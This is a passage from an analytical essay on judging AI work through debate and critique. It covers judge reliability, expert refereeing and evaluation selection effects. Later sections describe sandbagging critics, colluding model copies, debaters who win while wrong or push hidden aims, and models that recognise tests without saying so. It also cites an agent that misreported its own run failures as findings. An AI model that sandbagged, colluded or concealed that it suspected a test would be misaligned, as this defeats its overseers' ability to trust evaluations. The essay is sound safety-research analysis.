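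The agreement rates with GPT-5.4, which ranged from 88% to 96%, have the same weakness. Marro and colleagues also report F1 scores, which ignore cases where both verdicts were negative. If there were no such cases, an agreement rate of *a* would give an F1 score of 2*a* / (1 + *a*). For GPT-3.5, that is 2 × 0.953 / 1.953 = 0.976, which is the published figure, and the other seven published scores match the formula to within about 0.001. Almost all the agreements were therefore positive verdicts, and a model that always gave a positive verdict would have agreed with GPT-5.4 about as often. The rates don't show that weak models can recognise a bad objection, and they are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that finding mistakes is easier than avoiding them.

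One published case shows GPT-3.5 getting an easy verdict wrong. An answer about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces mislabeled the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, one measure of an operator's size, as the trace norm, which is a different measure. The critic pointed this out and the answerer conceded. Five judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 ruled for the answerer, even though it called the objection valid in its explanation. The judges had instructions to treat a concession as confirming the objection, so the other five could have reached the right verdict without knowing what either norm was.

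The questions were within human understanding. One asked for the singular points and genus of the curve *y*³ = *x*⁵ − *x*⁴, a textbook exercise in algebraic geometry. A stricter test would take mistakes that the strongest models made on research-level problems, add an equal number of plausible but false objections, and measure how often weak judges can tell the real mistakes from the false objections.

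### What a surviving answer can still get wrong

Answers often survived with very little scrutiny. In 1,201 of the answerers' 1,226 wins, the question's writer accepted the answer without objection. All the other models could attack the writer's own answer during screening, but only the writer examined each rival answer. A wrong answer to a weak model's question was therefore checked only by that weak model.

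Marro and colleagues looked for mistakes in the surviving answers by asking GPT-5.4 whether pairs of answers to the same question contradicted each other. It found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), and at least one answer in each of those must be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% in pairs that included GPT-3.5, but only three of the 1,570 pairs between frontier models contained a contradiction. That is encouraging, but this check misses mistakes that both models make, and strong models often share mistakes.

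An answer can win even when the judges know it is wrong. If the critic calls a proof circular but the real fault is a missing case, the objection fails under the rules and the answerer wins. This discourages vague objections, but it means a win doesn't always reflect the judges' opinion of the answer.

An evaluator can guarantee an answer that survives checking only if they know how likely each check is to expose a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 1,000 requirements and violates one, checking 20 at random will miss the violation 98% of the time. A critic who points to the violation lets the organiser confirm it with a single check. But if the critic reports nothing, the organiser can't calculate the chance that the schedule is sound without knowing how often the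 critic misses violations.

### Two days of refereeing

Most evaluators of difficult work in 2026 relied on experts to judge it as a whole. Epoch AI recommends evaluating AI systems through the existing ways people judge each other's work, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the usual criteria. The First Proof project borrowed the methods of mathematics journals. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report testing four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions the contributors had never published.

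The systems produced 39 solutions, which thirty specialists graded at Harvard over two days in June. Two or three referees graded each solution without being told which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, and the first two ratings counted as passes. A gap needed only a minor revision if the referee judged that a competent mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. The organisers read the referees' reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

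Seven problems received at least one passing solution. Each contributor had supplied a proof, but referees couldn't grade an AI's answer only by comparing it with that proof, because some systems used a different approach. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system solved six or seven problems; the count is uncertain because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions.

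If all 30 referees worked two eight-hour days, each solution took about 12 hours of expert time. Marro and colleagues' adjudicators spent about half an hour per claim, or 90 hours on 186 disputed claims, including some from preliminary experiments. The mathematics in First Proof was much harder, so this comparison overstates the time saved, but it suggests why evaluators would want experts to judge single objections rather than whole solutions.

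A critic might have helped the First Proof referees, who often found that a solution handled routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one, calling it a "standard argument" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. A critic could object to either fault as obscure or incorrect, and a referee could check the objection by going straight to the step or looking up the paper. But deciding whether a gap is fatal requires understanding the whole proof. Mathematicians' usual instincts may not help, either. After the first round, Abouzaid said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models made mistakes no human who understood the vocabulary would make.

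### Grading work by an employer's standard

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

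Some faults were easy to point to. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A critic could cite the limit and the empty outputs, and a judge with no research experience could confirm both. Other faults were matters of overall quality. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, and the problem wasn't any single label or line.

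Hong (2026) describes a November follow-up with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met the employee standard, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

### What capability and safety assessors use

In a report from the evaluation organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. Supporters of debate expect it to be useful in this situation. But there is no clear documented case of a laboratory or government institute using debate or consultancy to grade a capability or safety assessment. Developers' system cards, the long reports that accompany new models, may mention uses that few people have noticed.

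The nearest published method comes from UK AISI and is described in *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink). The evaluators asked models for step-by-step laboratory plans. One task was to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the modified gene spread through pollen. A language model graded each plan ten times against an expert-written rubric, and the evaluators used the median. Grades ran from 0 to 10, and 5 or more meant the plan was feasible.

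Experts applied the same rubric to a small set of plans that the automatic grader had rated feasible, and they lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. Many of the plans used a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant) where the rubric required a named one, and the grader had been too lenient about this. Taking the median of ten gradings didn't correct the problem because the grader was lenient each time.

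In some runs, a second copy of the tested model criticised the plan, only to help the first copy improve it before grading. The evaluators could instead show the criticism to the grader. A grader can confirm an objection such as "the plan does not specify a vector" by searching the text, so a single critique might have prevented many of the inflated scores. The tested models date from 2024, and current graders may be stricter without this help.

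Elsewhere, evaluators mostly try to improve rubrics or check automatic graders against human ones. RAND, an American research organisation, compared five ways for language models to apply a rubric to work that experts had already graded. None used an adviser or an opponent. Scale AI describes a separate test that compares the automated judges for PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, with expert graders.

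*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes an automatic judge for freelance projects that opens the AI's work and a person's work in real applications and inspects both as a client would. The centre concluded that human judges are still necessary. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. A critic could have exposed this by telling the judge to compare the two files.

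### Faults that nobody can point to

Marro and colleagues say that their method works best where wrong answers usually contain a mistake that someone can check in isolation. They warn against stretching it to ethical reasoning, creative writing or policy analysis. Most of the work that evaluators care about contains both kinds of fault:

| Work | A fault that one check can settle | A fault that requires judging the whole |
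|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A lemma has a counterexample | A gap may or may not be repairable |
| Laboratory plan | The plan doesn't name its vector | The steps are plausible but unlikely to work together |
| Research project | An output limit caused 22% of runs to fail | The experiment wasn't worth running |
| Chart | A bar has the wrong height | The design is too cluttered to communicate anything |

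For faults in the last column, a critic can give an opinion but no evidence that the judge can check, so the judge must again decide which side sounds better. Some errors in laboratory plans also appear only when somebody does the experiment.

Some correct answers are also hard to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, imagine debaters arguing about which word is most likely to come next in an unfinished document. A language model may predict the word very well from thousands of weak patterns that it can't explain, while a less likely word is easy to argue for. A debate could then favour the worse answer. The same could happen wherever experience is more reliable than explicit reasoning, such as when a doctor recognises a disease at a glance or an editor senses that a project will fail.

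Breaking an argument into steps doesn't always help people judge it, even when each step looks easy to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

Evaluators can avoid these problems by testing only work with checkable faults, but their scores will then be too high. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing software benchmarks contain too few "fuzzy" tasks, whose results are hard to grade, and may therefore overestimate how well models handle long projects. It proposes building tests from work that engineers are already doing. An engineer saves the state of the project before starting, completes the task, and then grades an AI's attempt at the same task or checks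 an automatic judge's verdict. Having just done the work, the engineer can grade the attempt far more quickly than an outsider could, but this method only works for tasks that somebody can still do.

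## Whether the protocols hold when the debaters cannot be trusted

A critic has to be about as capable as the model whose work it criticises, and in a safety assessment the only model that capable may be the one under test. The case for measurement depends on nobody training a model against the judge's verdicts, which gives models less practice at exploiting the judge. But a model still brings to the debate the aims and habits it acquired in earlier training. In debate training, each side has a reason to expose the other because the loser's reward falls. An evaluation has no such reward, so the debaters oppose each other only because of their instructions and habits.

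There are still four reasons to doubt a verdict: a debater may withhold effort, two copies of a model may favour each other, a persuasive debater may win despite being wrong, and a model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested.

### Critics that hold back

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A critic that deliberately overlooks faults removes that advantage, and the judge can't distinguish it from a critic that searched hard and found nothing. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes between a model that hides a dangerous capability and one that underperforms on work that safety depends on, such as a security review. A critic in a safety assessment could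 sandbag in the second way.

Evaluators can test a critic by planting known errors and counting how many it reports, but the planted errors have to be as hard to find as the real ones. Evaluators may not be able to write errors that hard. Difficulty matters because a critic may withhold only the hard errors, as models in the same paper were trained to do with vulnerabilities. If 45 of 50 planted errors are easy to find, such a critic can report 90% of the planted errors while withholding every hard one.

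Reading the transcripts may not help either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators used extensive transcript analysis and prompting but failed to detect a model trained to underperform. Its failures looked ordinary, whereas an earlier model had sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a more indirect test. It gives a model the same questions with and without a note saying that they are part of a dangerous-capability evaluation and that a high score leads to retraining. If the model does worse with the note, that is evidence that it might sandbag elsewhere. Evaluators could test a critic the same way, by telling it in half the trials that a successful objection will get the model retrained.

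So far there is better evidence that models can sandbag than that they do it unprompted. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models sometimes underperformed when prompted to, but that it had found no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously, according to a law firm's summary (CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, 2026). Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models. Those results are reassuring about the models tested, but newer models may behave differently.

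### Debaters that favour each other

In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, Buck Shlegeris objected that using trained debaters to catch rare catastrophic actions is basically the same as having one untrusted model monitor another, so developers have to worry about collusion. Using debaters from different developers reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the models can still share blind spots or aims.

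Copies of one model could collude without communicating. If a model has a reason to hide a flaw in its work, a copy may recognise the flaw and have the same reason to ignore it. Assigning the copy to attack the work doesn't solve this, since it can raise a weak objection without mentioning the real flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers guarantees based on strategies that are best whatever the opponent does, but a debater follows such a strategy only if it is trying to win.

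Telling debaters that they are being monitored may do little to prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly when they set prices in a simulated market. In one condition, agents told that someone would monitor their thoughts colluded significantly more, but their written reasoning did not look noticeably more or less collusive. Setting prices is quite different from debating, but the result is a reason not to treat a debater's visible reasoning as proof of good faith.

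Evaluators can test for collusion more directly by giving the same flawed work to a copy of the model that wrote it and to a critic from another company. If the copy is as good as the other critic at finding flaws in other models' work but misses many more in its own, evaluators shouldn't trust it to critique its own work. The copy might share the original model's blind spots instead of colluding with it, but the verdict would be unreliable either way.

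### Debaters that win while wrong

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested part of this idea on 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. They first recorded which side each of four models favoured, then had the models argue for and against their own views. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Yet when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated the ones against the debater's own view higher, particularly for clarity and relevance.

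The first finding supports debate, but a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer has the same advantage as one who believes the right answer. The models also tended to choose whichever side they expected the judge to prefer, even when they had favoured the other, so evaluators running an open debate should tell the debaters as little as possible about the judge.

Subjective questions have no answer key, so this experiment couldn't count wrong verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones on such questions than in mathematics. It also notes that its judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so people overseeing a far more capable AI might make different kinds of mistakes.

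Even a correct verdict can leave the judge with a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) is about a debater that wants to win but also has a hidden aim. Often many true arguments would win, so the debater can pick the ones that also serve that aim. For example, it might correctly show that a program has no backdoor, but use only facts that make the model that wrote the program seem trustworthy in general. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can slip in a little extra information each round without hurting its chances of winning, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a reason to keep debates short and to ask the judge only about the disputed claim.

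### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, a judge can correctly approve everything it does and the evaluator will still be wrong about how it behaves in use. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found signs of this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected an evaluation, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern, but the suspicion may not have caused the difference. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then followed the unsafe instruction because it guessed that it was expected to.

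Evaluators can't rely on models to disclose when they suspect they are being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

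Measurement does have an advantage here, because evaluators can collect work that a model did for real users and have debaters argue about it later. The model had less reason to suspect a test when it did that work. The debaters may still realise that they are taking part in an evaluation, so evaluators have to check whether they are holding back or colluding.

### When the judge is much weaker than the debaters

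In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games to estimate how often oversight succeeds as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. In the debate game, two debaters argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and oversight succeeded if a judge picked the right answer. In the other games, the overseer had to expose a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, find a backdoor in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulation.

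They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. If one model's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the chance that it wins a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A gap of 400 points gives the stronger model a 91% chance. At that gap, Engels and colleagues estimated the following rates of successful oversight:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
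| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which each trusted model helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one. Success becomes less likely as the gap widens further. Debate has a far higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others. At a 400-point gap, debate is less than two percentage points better than chance.

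A more encouraging result is that more capable judges did better on three of the four question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. A possible explanation is that a more capable dishonest debater also faces a more capable opponent. An evaluator who can't shrink the gap by weakening the debaters may still be able to find a more capable judge.

These numbers are all rough because each set had only 20 questions. The figures for a 400-point gap are also extrapolated from fitted lines, since the strongest and weakest models tested were 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters really opposed each other, and they produced deception only by prompting for it. Their results therefore don't show how well debate would work if the debaters colluded or held back.

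### How much a lie would gain

A judge's accuracy says little about untrustworthy debaters if the ones in the test were mostly honest. The agent score difference (ASD), which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed in their 2025 benchmark, compares how well an agent does by arguing for the truth and by arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log *p*_true − log *p*_false.

Here *p*_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent argues for it, and *p*_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an agent argues for that one. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, so an agent scores slightly higher by arguing for the true answer. Under OpenTrust, an imaginary protocol where the judge always believes the agent, both are 1, so the ASD is zero no matter how honest the agents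 are.

When equally capable debaters speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so the ASD carries the same information as the judge's confidence in the right answer. The ASD is more useful for comparing debate with other protocols. The researchers' experiment used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*p*_true − *p*_false) and ranges from −2 to 2. The table gives the scores from the small grade-school mathematics test described earlier.

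| Protocol | ASD | Gap between *p*_true and *p*_false |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 62 points |
| A single argument, with no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Assigned consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

The researchers estimate how agents might respond to these incentives by assuming that an agent argues for the truth with probability e^ASD / (1 + e^ASD). This probability is about 80% for debate, 77% for an unaided judge and 57% to 59% for consultancy. On these easy problems, debate encourages agents to argue for the truth much more than consultancy does, but only slightly more than an unaided judge does.

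Even when a protocol is used only to measure and not to give the agent an incentive, the ASD shows how well a debater's lie would work. The average can be high even if lying scores better than telling the truth on a few questions, and a model trying to get one dangerous action past the judge needs only one of them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at the worst scores. Any version of the measure needs questions with known answers and models that lie convincingly on request, though a model with its own reasons to lie might lie more convincingly.

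### How repeated evaluation becomes selection

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a strong case for keeping tests out of training. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train a model to pass, it may learn to hide its misalignment, leaving the chance that it is aligned at around 10%. If they instead discard each model that fails and try another method at random, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, though they would have to train five or six models on average to find one.

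The benefit depends on having a good test and on some of the methods working. If only 1% of models are aligned and the test passes them twice as often as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. The essay also concedes that developers don't choose methods at random, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

That is how evaluation can shape models even if nobody trains on the verdicts. Suppose a developer has four versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score:

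| Version | True accuracy | Judge's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | −3 | 69% |
| B | 70% | +5 | 75% |
| C | 68% | −1 | 67% |
| D | 74% | −1 | 73% |

The judge's errors average zero, but the developer releases B, which is less accurate than both A and D, because B's wrong answers are unusually convincing. Correcting the score for the judge's usual error rates doesn't fix this. If the judge accepts 32% of B's wrong answers instead of the 20% in the earlier example, the corrected score is five points too high.

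Selection usually does improve accuracy, but by less than the scores suggest. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give formulas for how much. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the versions' true accuracy and *e* that of the judge's errors. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score exceeds the average version's by

κ√(*s*² + *e*²),

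and only a share *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) of that lead is real. The factor κ is about 1.03 for four versions and 1.77 for 16. If *s* is 3 points and *e* is 4, the best of four versions leads by 5.2 points, of which 1.9 are real and 3.3 come from the judge's errors. With 16 versions, the lead is 8.9 points, of which 3.2 are real.

Hu and Tang apply the formulas to chance errors, which disappear when someone retests the winner on new questions. But a version whose wrong answers fool the judge will keep fooling the same judge on the new questions too. As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes, when candidates have different biases, choosing the winner also selects for bias. If each new set of four versions varies around the previous winner in the same way, five rounds raise the score by about 26 points but accuracy by only about nine. This selection pressure is much weaker than in a training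 run, but it builds up over successive releases.

Chance errors alone can be large. Hu and Tang had models rewrite their own instructions and keep any change that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final scores were higher than accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by one to five points when it had 256. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar drop for software built around a model. Three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on a fresh test.

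New questions don't correct for the judge's lasting biases, so a developer also needs a different judge or, better, experts. As calculated earlier, experts would have to grade about 385 of the chosen version's answers to measure its accuracy to within five percentage points. If the developer dislikes the result and uses it to pick another version, the experts' grades become part of the selection, and the developer needs new grades to check that version.
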